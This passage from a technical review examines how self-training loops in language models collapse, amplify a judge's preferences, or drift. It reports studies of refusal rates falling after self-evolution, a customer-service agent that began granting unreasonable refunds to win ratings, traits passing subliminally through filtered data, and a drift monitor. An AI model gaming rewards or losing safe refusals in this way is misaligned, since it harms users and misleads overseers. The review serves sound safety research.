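The shift grows by a factor of $e^{\Lambda}$. If it becomes large enough to overturn the problems that favour the other answer, every problem ends with the same answer. In Ding's simulations, this happened at $\Lambda\approx2.6$, or roughly thirteenfold growth. The critical number of problems is therefore

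$$N_c=\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\ln\big(0.096/F(a)\big)}$$

For an initial logit of 0.5, $F(a)=0.0576$ and the logarithm is about 0.514. With a coupling of 0.1, the critical number is $2.6/(0.01\times0.514)$, or about 500 problems. Doubling the coupling to 0.2 cuts this to a quarter, about 126. The simulations gave 536 for a coupling of 0.1 and roughly 100 for 0.2.

The value of 500 lies between the stable and unstable set sizes that He and colleagues found, but this is not evidence for the theory. The formula can produce almost any threshold depending on the coupling's value, and nobody has measured the coupling in their language model.

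In the simulations, raising the model's initial confidence from a logit of 0.15 to 1.1 raised the critical number from 189 to 8,740, and no run collapsed above 1.32. This fits the finding by Shafayat and colleagues that training on thousands of easy problems, on which the model's answers already agreed, was safer than training on the full collection.

The theory fits less well for the number of answers per problem. In Ding's simulations, the model could train on more problems without collapsing when it gave more answers to each, and the threshold rose from 548 problems at three answers to 1,557 at sixteen. He et al. found that a language model collapsed sooner when it gave more answers. The two results are compatible in principle, since one concerns whether a run collapses and the other how quickly, but the theory did not predict the language model result.

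### Tests in a small Transformer

Ding also tested the account on a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. The network received six digits and had to decide whether the first three added up to more than the last three. After brief training with correct answers, it was trained on majority-vote rewards alone. Ding did 924 such runs.

Ding built one version of the network to reverse its answer whenever the two halves of the input were swapped. This cancelled any bias towards the same answer on all inputs, and none of its 168 runs collapsed. Ding then added an adjustable shared bias. When the bias's effect was at least as strong as a problem's effect on its own logit, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. These results are good evidence that a shared bias can cause collapse. In an ordinary network, collapse was more common when there were more problems and when the starting model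 was less confident.

Predicting which networks would collapse proved much harder. Ding measured the couplings in each network before majority-vote training and used them in a simulation. For each setup and number of problems, the simulation predicted whether most runs would collapse. It was right in 71% of cases, but always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The simulation ranked the riskier setups above the safer ones fairly well. It erred mainly by predicting too few collapses, 46% of runs when 71% actually collapsed.

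One confident network had a predicted growth factor that rounded to zero, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The theory assumes that couplings stay fixed, but they changed greatly during training in some networks. They changed much less in the ordinary networks, including this one, so Ding has no confirmed explanation for that network's collapses.

Ding also tried adding a reward for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch. When strong enough, this reward stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network adopted another confident rule that split the inputs about evenly and had nothing to do with the sums. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the account is a plausible but not established explanation of the language-model results.

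### A guarantee about confidence

In apparent contrast to these results, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* gives a mathematical guarantee for iterative self-rewarding and describes it as a safeguard against collapse. The reward in the paper is the model's own log-probability.

In each round, the model generates $n$ pairs of answers, and a form of DPO trains the next model on the differences in their rewards. Call the answer that a model considers most likely its favourite, and let $u_T$ be the share of prompts on which the model after $T$ rounds gives its favourite a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem states that, with high probability,

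$$u_T\lesssim\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\right)$$

Here $\kappa_0$ measures the original model's uncertainty as the average of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of its most likely answer. The term containing $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially over the rounds. The value $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the run gives its most likely answer, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely.

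The proof assumes that the model can represent the ideal update and that $\beta$, a constant in the training objective, is small enough for the sample size. It also requires $c$ and $\gamma$ to stay above zero in every round and for every prompt. Since $c$ and $\gamma$ depend on the later models, the theorem assumes part of the stability it is meant to explain.

For long answers, $c$ can be so small that the bound rules out nothing. If the favourite answer has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, its total probability is about 0.00003. With 10,000 pairs per round, $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=0.5$, the part of the bound that never shrinks is then about 3.9, but a share of prompts cannot exceed 1.

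Even where the bound is informative, it concerns confidence and not quality. The ideal update shows this directly. Rewarding log-probability raises every answer's probability to some power $s$ greater than 1 and then rescales:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x)\propto\pi_t(y|x)^s$$

$\beta$ appears in different places in the paper's general objective and its training loss, so $s$ is $1+\beta$ under the first and $1+1/\beta$ under the second. Both values exceed 1 and keep the answers in the same order. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 40% and another wrong answer 10%. With $s=2$, the probabilities change as follows.

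| Round | Favourite, wrong | Right answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 2 | 71% | 29% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 86% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

This model's score on the theorem's measure improves every round, and a model that answers "1" to every prompt with complete certainty would get a perfect score.

The guarantee is therefore consistent with the experiments. It describes much the same sharpening as He and colleagues do, but defines the resulting confidence as success. It also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of its loss, so it leaves out Ding's mechanism, in which the shared bias arises from the way individual gradient steps on some problems affect others.

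The theorem assumes a fixed answer length, so it doesn't cover a problem that appears when length can vary. The probability reward used by He and colleagues is the exponential of this log-probability, so it ranks answers in the same order. When their model could choose how much to write, it learned to give very short answers.

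## How a small preference in the judge grows over many rounds

Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself amplifies whatever it already favours. A judge can add a preference of its own, such as one for longer or more cheerful answers. If that preference is weak, one round of training barely changes the model. But the next round starts from the changed model, and the judge pushes it in the same direction again.

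### A judge that picks one style 55% of the time

Suppose a model writes in two equally good styles, A and B, and a share $x$ of its answers are in style A. In each round, it writes two answers to every prompt, the judge picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. The two answers differ in style for a share $2x(1-x)$ of the prompts, and in those cases the judge picks A 55% of the time. The share of A among the picks is therefore

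$$x^2+0.55\cdot 2x(1-x)=x+0.1x(1-x)$$

Each round changes the share of style A by at most 2.5 points, but it multiplies the odds, $x/(1-x)$, by 1.10 to 1.11, so the changes compound.

The loop can instead accumulate data, keeping the original batch and adding an equally large batch of picks each round. After round $t$, the newest batch makes up $1/(t+1)$ of the pool, so A's share rises by only $0.1x(1-x)/(t+1)$. The table also includes a loop that replaces its data each round but takes 10% of every training set from the original real data.

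| Rounds | Replacement | Replacement with 10% real data | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 24% | 22% |
| 10 | 40% | 31% | 23% |
| 30 | 83% | 40% | 25% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 42% | 28% |
| Limit | 100% | 42% | 100% |

Accumulating data slows the drift but never stops it, because the sum $\frac12+\frac13+\frac14+\dots$ grows without limit. Style A reaches half of all answers after 15 rounds if new data replaces the old, and after about 1.6 million rounds if the data accumulates. Sampling error stays bounded under accumulation because it has no consistent direction from round to round.

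The example is an illustration, not a forecast for any real model. It assumes that batches are large, that the judge has the same taste on every prompt and never changes, and that each new model reproduces the styles in its training data exactly. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. If each model reproduced only 90% of A's share, A would slowly disappear despite the judge's preference for it, because $0.9\times1.1$ is less than 1. Training on preference pairs could instead make A's share grow faster, since it pushes the model away from rejected answers as well as towards chosen ones.

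### Where repeated selection ends

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, someone chooses one of $K$ outputs, with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the reward of output $x$. A 55% preference between two outputs corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.2. If the next model learns the distribution of chosen outputs exactly, then

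$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{t}[e^{r}]+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward among the original model's possible outputs. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance, so the average reward keeps rising for as long as outputs differ in reward. The process uses up those differences, and the variance eventually falls to zero.

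As the number of rounds grows, the model converges on producing only the outputs with the highest reward, provided that the original model gave them some probability. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they keep their original relative frequencies, so the only remaining variety is among them.

Ferbach and colleagues also found that, when $K$ is very large, $t$ rounds of selection have the same effect as one ideal reinforcement-learning run that maximises the reward minus $1/t$ times the KL divergence from the original model. The KL penalty is therefore thirty times weaker after thirty rounds than after one, even though no setting has changed. Larger $K$ also speeds up the drift. With the same reward gap and a very large number of candidates, style A would go from 20% to 31% in three rounds and to 99% in thirty.

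Mixing in real data changes where the drift ends. In the two-style example, A settles at 92% with 1% real data, 42% with 10%, and 22% with 50%. At each of these levels, the effect of the judge's preference balances the effect of the real data. Ferbach and colleagues proved a bound on the total KL divergence that requires more than half of the data to be real for choices between two outputs, and more than three quarters for choices among four.

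Real data also make the outcome less sensitive to small differences between judges. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) extended the theory to raters who disagree with one another and choose inconsistently, in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*. They proved that without real data, a small change in the reward can lead to a completely different limit. In the two-style example, the loop ends with only A if the judge picks A 51% of the time, and with only B if the judge picks A 49% of the time. With 10% real data, the final share of A is 23% with the first judge and 17% with the second.

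Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on a generator of small photographs from ten classes, such as aeroplanes and dogs. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 selected from them. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the generator collapsed to aeroplanes.

The team then used the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose as the reward. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became steadily more unequal. When two thirds of the data was real, the proportions stayed roughly even while the reward still rose and then levelled off. Real data may protect less well against deliberate manipulation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that, in experiments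 on the same kind of photographs, a limited amount of real data did not protect the model against hostile selection.

### Biases that grow without a judge

The way a model produces its answers can also act as a preference. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of health workers, two thirds nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the images to distinguish them. A classifier that always gives its most likely answer labels everyone a nurse, and its successor learns from those labels. A classifier that instead samples its answers from its own probabilities keeps the ratio at two to one.

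Taori and Hashimoto studied accumulating loops in which each round adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the latest model. If training never shifts a model's bias more than $\delta$ away from that of its data, the total shift stays below

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

however long the loop runs. When the model labels 80% of the new examples, the limit is five times $\delta$. Without new human labels, there is no limit.

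The experiments used image models and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but few later studies have followed a bias for as many rounds.

| Task | Rounds | New data from the model | What they measured | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs, half of them dogs | 90 | 80% | Share labelled as dogs | Up 0.8 points |
| The same | 90 | 50% | Share labelled as dogs | Up 0.3 points |
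| Labelling people in activities with mostly female labels | 16 | 80% | Share labelled female | 90% to 97% |
| The same | 16 | 50% | Share labelled female | 90% to 95% |
| Completing text, near-random sampling | 13 | 80% | Quotation marks per text | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Completing text, beam search | 13 | 80% | Quotation marks per text | 2.5 to 5.7 |

About 70% of the original labels in the activity data were female. The first model added 20 points of bias before any feedback, and the next 16 rounds added five to seven more. The dog classifier became more accurate as its bias grew, because its training set was also growing.

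A bias can also grow in a direction that looks like progress. The share of toxic text was 23% in the training data and 14.5% in the first model's output with beam search, and the loop lowered it further to 11.5%.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measured how accurately language models predicted men's and women's occupations from short biographies. When models were repeatedly trained on synthetic text, the accuracy gap between men and women generally widened before scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell significantly. With human-written text, the gap stayed roughly between 11 and 13 points.

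### When traits grow and when they fade

Training a model on its own outputs does not by itself strengthen its traits. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a tendency to give harmful advice. They trained each later model on outputs from the one before, and GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its score in round 4 or later was at least 15 points above its starting value.

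When each round trained the original model again to imitate the latest outputs, traits mostly stayed level or faded. One trait stayed level for 20 rounds. Of 270 runs that used generated documents, only 12 amplified the trait.

Amplification was also unreliable in chat training. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that began with 24 examples of it, but faded with 26. The trait never grew when the team repeated one of these runs ten times from the same starting model with new random seeds. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten repeats. Models whose traits grew usually became less coherent, and one ended up writing mostly lucky emojis.

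These results are consistent with the two-style example. Nothing in the imitation runs selected for the trait, and without selection the example also predicts no growth on average. Roe and colleagues' 15-point threshold could also miss a slow drift. In the example with 10% real data, style A gains only 11 points in ten rounds, which they would not count as amplification.

The researchers did find reliable growth when they used DPO and continued from the latest weights each round. The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, so every round pushed the model further from its starting point. Superstitious optimism and a mystical, emotional tone both grew under a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. Coherence scores usually stayed fairly high, although sentences became very short.

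Restarting from the original model each round removed most of this growth. Some growth remained only when the team combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even then it stopped after the second round. A restarted model has to relearn all its changes from the original in each round, which probably limits how much it can change.

Instead of a judge, the experiment used a rule that always favoured the newest model's answer, a far stronger preference than 55%. Roe and colleagues suggest that users who consistently prefer agreeable answers could exert similar pressure in practice. Nobody has shown how weak such a preference can be before the losses from imitation cancel its effect.

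### Safety behaviour over repeated self-improvement

A loop can also weaken behaviour that its reward does not measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied Absolute-Zero, in which a model invents programming tasks and learns by solving them. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights for 200 steps, and measured every ten steps how often the models responded safely to harmful requests. The rate fell gradually in both, although the reward did not involve such requests and the training data contained no explicitly harmful material.

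A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate, so the decline was not trivial to reverse. But the decline may reflect forgetting more than a growing preference for harm. Testing whether self-generated tasks caused it would require training the same models for just as long on programming tasks written by people.

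Shao and colleagues report larger changes in systems whose weights stayed fixed. One programming agent, built on a Qwen model with 480 billion weights, saved strategies from past tasks in a memory. After three rounds, its refusal rate on harmful programming requests had fallen from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the rate to 66.9%.

In a simulated customer-service job, an agent with a similar memory behaved steadily until it suddenly broke down at round 60 of 100. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. A test that stopped at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. However, the team checked only ten test requests every ten rounds, in a single simulated setting.

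Another experiment used 20 rounds of automated search to improve the steps a programming agent followed. The final version wrote three solutions and chose among them, tending to pick the more detailed ones. For harmful requests, more detail often meant a more usable attack. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

In the last three cases, deleting the memory or restoring the old procedure would return the system to its earlier state. The cases show that an agent's behaviour can change quickly, but not that the underlying model has new values.

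### Traits that pass through filtered data

Filtering the training text may not stop a trait from spreading. In subliminal learning, first reported by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, a "teacher" model with some trait produces data unrelated to it, and a "student" model trained on those data acquires the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual setup in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removes everything except correctly formatted numbers. After training on these lists, the student is more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

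The effect also occurs with ordinary text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a preference for dolphins passed to the student through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text. The student's preference rose by 19.1 percentage points, and by 18.1 points even when the text contradicted it.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. A self-training loop always meets that condition, so a trait could pass from one round to the next even if someone removed every visible sign of it from each batch.

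But Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. In one test, a Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of answers before training and in 50.4% afterwards. When they left out the system prompt that had accompanied the training examples, the figure was only 12.9%. The effect weakened when the trained addition was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

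The title of Cloud and colleagues' paper goes further than this evidence. They found the effect reliably in OpenAI models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

A judge may pass on a trait through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had student models with 1 to 2 billion weights write lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model that the researchers had prompted or trained to favor a certain animal. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. The student never saw anything the judge had written.

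After 80 gradient steps, the student's preference between two animals had shifted towards the judge's in 17 of 48 setups. In these setups, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed by only about 2% to 18% between students trained under opposite judges. Removing only the difference between the two judges' scores eliminated the effect. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge was a different model from the student, which makes the risk more specific to self-rewarding loops.

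They also tested judges with a strong preference for being rude, harsh or persuasive. By the last step, six of the 12 setups had shifted clearly, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it. The students' choices between descriptions of themselves changed by at most one percentage point.

A shift of that size could matter if every round repeated it in the same direction, which is how the preference compounds in the two-style example. But these were single short runs, and in some of them the direction reversed as the student changed.

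### Whether the drift reaches a model's values

To count as a lasting change in values, a change should remain in the weights, appear in many unrelated situations and survive further training. The continued DPO runs meet the first condition, but Roe and colleagues planted the traits deliberately and tested each with only 12 single questions. The Absolute-Zero runs changed the weights without anyone planting a trait, but the drop in safe responses to harmful requests could mean that the model lost a habit of refusing, not that it gained a new goal. These studies make lasting drift plausible, but none showed a judge's weak preference growing into a broad change in values.

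Common preference datasets may also amplify style much more than values. *Value Drifts* (2025) examined two standard datasets and found that the chosen and rejected answers differed mostly in length, tone or wording, and only slightly in the positions they took. If a loop selected answers on the same grounds, the model's answers would probably become wordier long before the positions in them changed.

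Few papers study closed loops that can change their own evaluators. Nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed study improvement against a fixed, external standard.

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring framework of the same name on Qwen3-8B. Its Goal Drift Index tries to measure drift directly by combining four kinds of change from the starting model's answers: meaning (38% of the weight), the statistical distribution of outputs (29%), structure (21%) and vocabulary (12%).

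The team ran up to 20 cycles on each of 189 tasks. Quality scores rose by 18.3% on programming tasks, 16.8% on mathematics tasks and 3.8% on truthfulness tasks. The index rose early and levelled off after three to five cycles. It averaged 0.335, below the warning threshold of 0.44.

These cycles revise answers through prompts and do not retrain the model, so the result doesn't measure drift in its weights. The low average is also partly due to the design, because a task stops as soon as its index passes the threshold. The index cannot distinguish improvement from drift, since a corrected answer also differs from the original in meaning and structure. The paper says in one place that 27.5% of tasks settled before the cycle limit and in another that 91.5% did.

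## What an outside check or a supply of harder tasks changes

An outside check is a test whose result does not depend on the model's own judgment, such as running a program or verifying a proof. When such a check decides the rewards, a loop can no longer amplify a judge's preferences or reward the model for agreeing with itself. But the model still trains on its own outputs, so it can lose rare solutions, and one bad update can degrade the training data for the next one.

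### A collapse with correct rewards

In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Jianzhe Lin of Meta trained Qwen-2.5-7B to solve competitive programming problems. A grader ran each program and gave a reward of 1 if it worked and 0 if it did not. In a single diagnostic run, pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt, rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps and fell to nearly zero by step 200. The grader and the type of problem stayed the same throughout.

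Lin used REINFORCE, the simplest form of reinforcement learning, which raises an answer's log-probability in proportion to its reward. Lin suggests that continued training narrowed the model around patterns that happened to earn rewards and overwrote its broader programming ability. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards without a similar collapse, so whether a model collapses must depend on more than whether the reward is correct.

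A KL penalty did not help. Lin ran three 50-step campaigns in a row, each starting from the previous one's final model. They ended at 6%, 75% and 22% without a penalty, and at 7%, 10% and 8% with a fixed one. Lin attributes this to the penalty holding the model close to a damaged version of itself after a collapse. That cannot explain the first campaign, which collapsed even though its reference was the intact original model. Lin reports no spread across seeds for this comparison, and all the starting scores are multiples of 1/16, which suggests that some readings rest on only 16 answers.

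The main experiment linked ten campaigns of up to 20 steps each and used several random seeds. Lin tried three remedies:

- CARE compares each campaign's final score with its best, then decides which saved model to continue from and for how long.
- Early stopping starts each campaign from the previous one's best model and ends it about three steps after the point where the previous one peaked.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the group-based method behind DeepSeek-R1, replaces REINFORCE and makes updates less noisy.

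| Method | Final pass@1, 3 billion weights | Final pass@1, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 4.9% (5 seeds) | 11.8% (5 seeds) |
| REINFORCE with CARE | 9.5% (5) | 13.8% (5) |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2% (5) | 22.2% (3) |
| GRPO | 6.8% (4 or 5) | 20.7% (5) |
| GRPO with CARE | 4.7% (4 or 5) | 20.4% (5) |
| GRPO with early stopping | not reported | 17.0% (3) |

CARE clearly helped the smaller model, beating plain REINFORCE on four of five seeds, but made no reliable difference to the larger one. GRPO did the opposite, improving what each campaign of the larger model passed on to the next. With REINFORCE, the average score at the end of a campaign fell from 19% in the first to 15% in the tenth, while with GRPO it rose from 19% to 21%.

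The average drop from a campaign's best reading to its last barely changed, at 17.6 points with REINFORCE and 16.5 with GRPO. Part of this drop would appear even in a stable run, because the highest of 20 noisy readings usually exceeds the last one.

None of the averages reached 25%, the untrained 7-billion-weight model's score in another of Lin's comparisons. But it is unclear how much ability the models lost, because the results differed between problem sets. After five REINFORCE campaigns, the 7-billion-weight models averaged 12.3% on one set, far below the 37.7% of an untrained 32-billion-weight model. On another set, they averaged 41.5%, above the larger model's 34.2%.

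### The same successes under different training objectives

A loop can save its successes and use them for supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcing them as they occur. In *Success Can Still Fail*, Ng and Dodgson (2026) did this with an agent that deletes unneeded files from a computer. An attempt succeeds if it removes at least 5% of the disposable files, leaves protected files alone and keeps the system usable.

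Each round trains a fresh LoRA adapter on the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The training data are up to three recent collections of successful attempts, each with about 1,000 examples, plus the same 500 examples every round. A run stops early if the agent produces too few successes.

Ng and Dodgson compared four versions of the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} w(p_i)\log p_i+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

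Here $p_i$ is the model's current probability for token $i$ of the training text. The first part pulls the model towards that text, and the second, the anchor, pulls it back towards the original model $\pi_0$. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every token equally, while the alternative weights each token by $p_i$, so less probable tokens count for less.

| Objective | Weight $w$ | Anchor $\lambda$ | Success at round 6 | Outcome of the three runs |
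|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | 3.2% | All stopped between rounds 6 and 8 |
| Anchored | 1 | 0.1 | 3.0% | All stopped between rounds 6 and 8 |
| Probability-weighted | $p$ | 0 | 22.2% | One stopped at round 6, two ended at 64.0% and 17.5% |
| Anchored and probability-weighted | $p$ | 0.1 | 61.5% | All completed ten rounds, averaging 92.3% |

The gradients may explain why neither change was enough alone. With equal weights, the pull on a training token's logit is $1-p$, which is 0.90 for a token with a probability of 0.1. Probability weighting reduces that to $p(1-p)$, or 0.09. The anchor's pull is $\lambda$ times the difference between the original and current probabilities. It is at most 0.1, so it can balance a pull of 0.09 but has little effect against one of 0.90. Ng and Dodgson's measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

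The probability-weighted runs did badly, but they produced good training data. Agents trained on the round-6 data in those runs averaged 22.2% success. When Ng and Dodgson trained fresh adapters on the same data using the anchored, weighted objective, the new agents averaged 66.8%.

This was possible because only successes pass the check, so an agent that usually fails supplies the same kind of record as one that usually succeeds, but more slowly. The round-6 data also came from the agents of rounds 3 to 5, not all of which were weak. In rounds 2 to 4, the probability-weighted agents succeeded more often than any others. Each round started again from the original model, so the new adapters did not inherit the weak agents' weights.

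Even ordinary fine-tuning reached 54.2% on the same data, so much of the problem was how the probability-weighted objective used them. Some data were still less useful than others with the check in place. The anchored, weighted objective reached only 29.3% success on data from the ordinary fine-tuning runs.

Changing the objective partway through a run had lasting effects. Runs that switched to the anchored, weighted objective at round 3 averaged 92.0% success by round 10 if they had started with ordinary fine-tuning, and 93.8% if they had started with the probability-weighted objective. Dropping the anchor at round 3 had the reverse effect, leaving success at 33.0%.

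The check did not control how the agents succeeded. In one run, success rose from 80 to 187 out of 200 test items between rounds 7 and 8, while the number of different cleanup scripts fell from 190 to 22. Ng and Dodgson compared three pairs of runs, in which one run had switched to the anchored, weighted objective at round 3 and the other had used it throughout. By round 9, both groups had a success rate of about 86%, but the training data within each pair had grown further apart. Two loops with the same check and similar scores can therefore develop different behaviour.

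These results cover one model, one task, three starting datasets and one training seed. A single-round experiment on another task suggested that ordinary fine-tuning may sometimes be better.

### Losing solutions that the check accepted

GRPO learns only from problems that the model sometimes solves, so the useful part of the training data changes as the model changes, even when every reward is correct and the problems stay the same. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this shift causes forgetting in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*.

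They saved the successful answers from GRPO runs and used them to fine-tune two copies of the starting model. One copy saw the answers in their original order and the other in random order. For each problem, the team recorded the highest success rate reached at any point, which splits the overall change into two parts:

$$\text{final}-\text{initial}=\underbrace{(\text{best}-\text{initial})}_{\text{gained}}-\underbrace{(\text{best}-\text{final})}_{\text{lost again}}$$

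When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained on programming answers in their original order, it gained 41.8 points but lost 12.4 of them. When it was trained on the same answers in random order, it gained 37.5 points and lost 4.3, so it finished 3.8 points higher. Across six combinations of model and task, the original order always caused more forgetting than a random order of the same answers, and in five it also gave a lower pass@64.

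A real loop can mix in old answers, though not ones it has yet to produce. Mixing in old answers reduced forgetting in all six cases and raised pass@64, but improved pass@1 in only three. In reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues report that replaying old successes gave similar or better pass@1 and left the model still able to solve more problems when given many attempts.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* that updates for other problems can still change a model's answers to problems it has already mastered. Over 200 steps of GRPO, the number of forgotten problems grew steadily while accuracy levelled off. When the team periodically retested mastered problems and returned the forgotten ones to training, accuracy kept rising with the same number of generated answers.

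Some losses may be hard to reverse. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) tracked a model's performance on 150 problems during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. At step 50, the model could solve 91 of them. By step 275, it no longer solved 33 of those, even in 2,048 attempts per problem, and it solved no new ones. The later model produced no answers in a readable format on these 33 problems, so part of the loss may be because it failed to finish properly, not because it lacked the ability to solve them.

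*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that training made some previously unsolved problems solvable within 256 attempts but made others unsolvable. Some problems that had become solvable by the second pass through the data were unsolvable again by the twentieth.

### Harder problems every round

A loop can avoid running out of useful problems if the problems get harder as the model improves. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) tested this on arithmetic, copying and mazes. Most of the models had only 14 million weights and no pretraining.

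Each model first trained on millions of easy problems with correct answers. In every later round, a program generated 50,000 slightly harder problems without answers, and the model supplied the answers itself. Training then continued on the original data and everything generated since, with about half the examples coming from the newest batch.

| Task | Hardest problems with given answers | Rounds | Result | Filter on the model's answers |
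|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits reversed | 16 digits | About 84 | Near-perfect at 100 digits | None |
| Copying digits | 10 digits | About 100 | Correct beyond 120 digits | None |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | 60 | Over 98% correct up to 70 digits | Remove unusually short answers |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 by 5 digits | 31 | Near-perfect at 9 by 9 | Remove short answers, require agreement |
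| Shortest path in a maze | 9 moves | About 20 | Successful up to 30 moves | Require agreement |

Reversed addition starts with the last digit, so each step depends on only a few input digits. The model's unfiltered answers to these problems were accurate enough to train on. Without filtering, the loop collapsed within ten rounds on ordinary addition and reached only 13.7% accuracy on 6-by-6-digit multiplication after seven rounds.

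The agreement filter used several models trained separately with different random seeds. For multiplication, it kept an answer only if at least four of five models gave it. On problems that multiplied a five-digit number by a six-digit one, this raised the share of correct training answers from 31% to 93.3%. For mazes, agreement among three models worked about as well as a program that checked every move and the destination.

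This seems to conflict with the collapse under majority-vote rewards, but in that case all the votes came from a single model. Lee and colleagues used votes from separately trained models, kept the original correct answers in the training data and supplied new problems every round. Any of these differences could explain the success, and no experiment tested them separately.

The loops also became more tolerant of difficulty as they ran. The number of extra digits a model could handle beyond its training data grew roughly in line with the number of rounds. If a model trained on $n$ digits can already manage $cn$ more, the next round can include all of them, so after $r$ rounds

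$$n_r=(1+c)^r\,n_0$$

With an invented value of $c=0.1$, growing from 16 to 100 digits would take 20 rounds instead of 84. In the multiplication experiment, a faster schedule reached 10 by 10 digits in 19 rounds instead of 41. But the team chose its faster schedules by comparing the model's answers with the correct ones, so these runs relied on outside information about the answers.

Errors still accumulated. Later models were less likely than earlier ones to correct wrong answers in the 19-digit training data, but many models still learned longer additions, treating the errors as exceptions. When the researchers inserted artificial errors, a loop tolerated more of them at round 20 than at round 5, but performance crashed at either point if there were enough errors.

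Addition suits this loop unusually well because longer additions use the same procedure as shorter ones. The loop also needs a reliable measure of difficulty and a model that can already solve problems slightly harder than those it was trained on. Lee and colleagues note that models lack this ability in multiplication when they don't write out the steps.

Researchers have to create hard problems for language models in other ways. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts the model partway through a wrong solution to a problem it now almost always solves. Gains from a fixed set of these partial solutions levelled off, but collecting new ones from the improved model brought further gains. This suggests that a lack of useful tasks caused part of the plateau.

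*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that ordinary training improved performance mainly on problems that were already easy. Training on hard problems helped models solve new ones but made them forget easier ones. Lee and colleagues' loops may have avoided this forgetting by keeping the easy problems in the training data.

### When the model checks its own answers

A model can check its own answers if checking is much easier than solving. In the Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right expression takes a search, but checking one takes only arithmetic. He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 4,000 such puzzles. The models wrote solutions and then judged whether each was correct.

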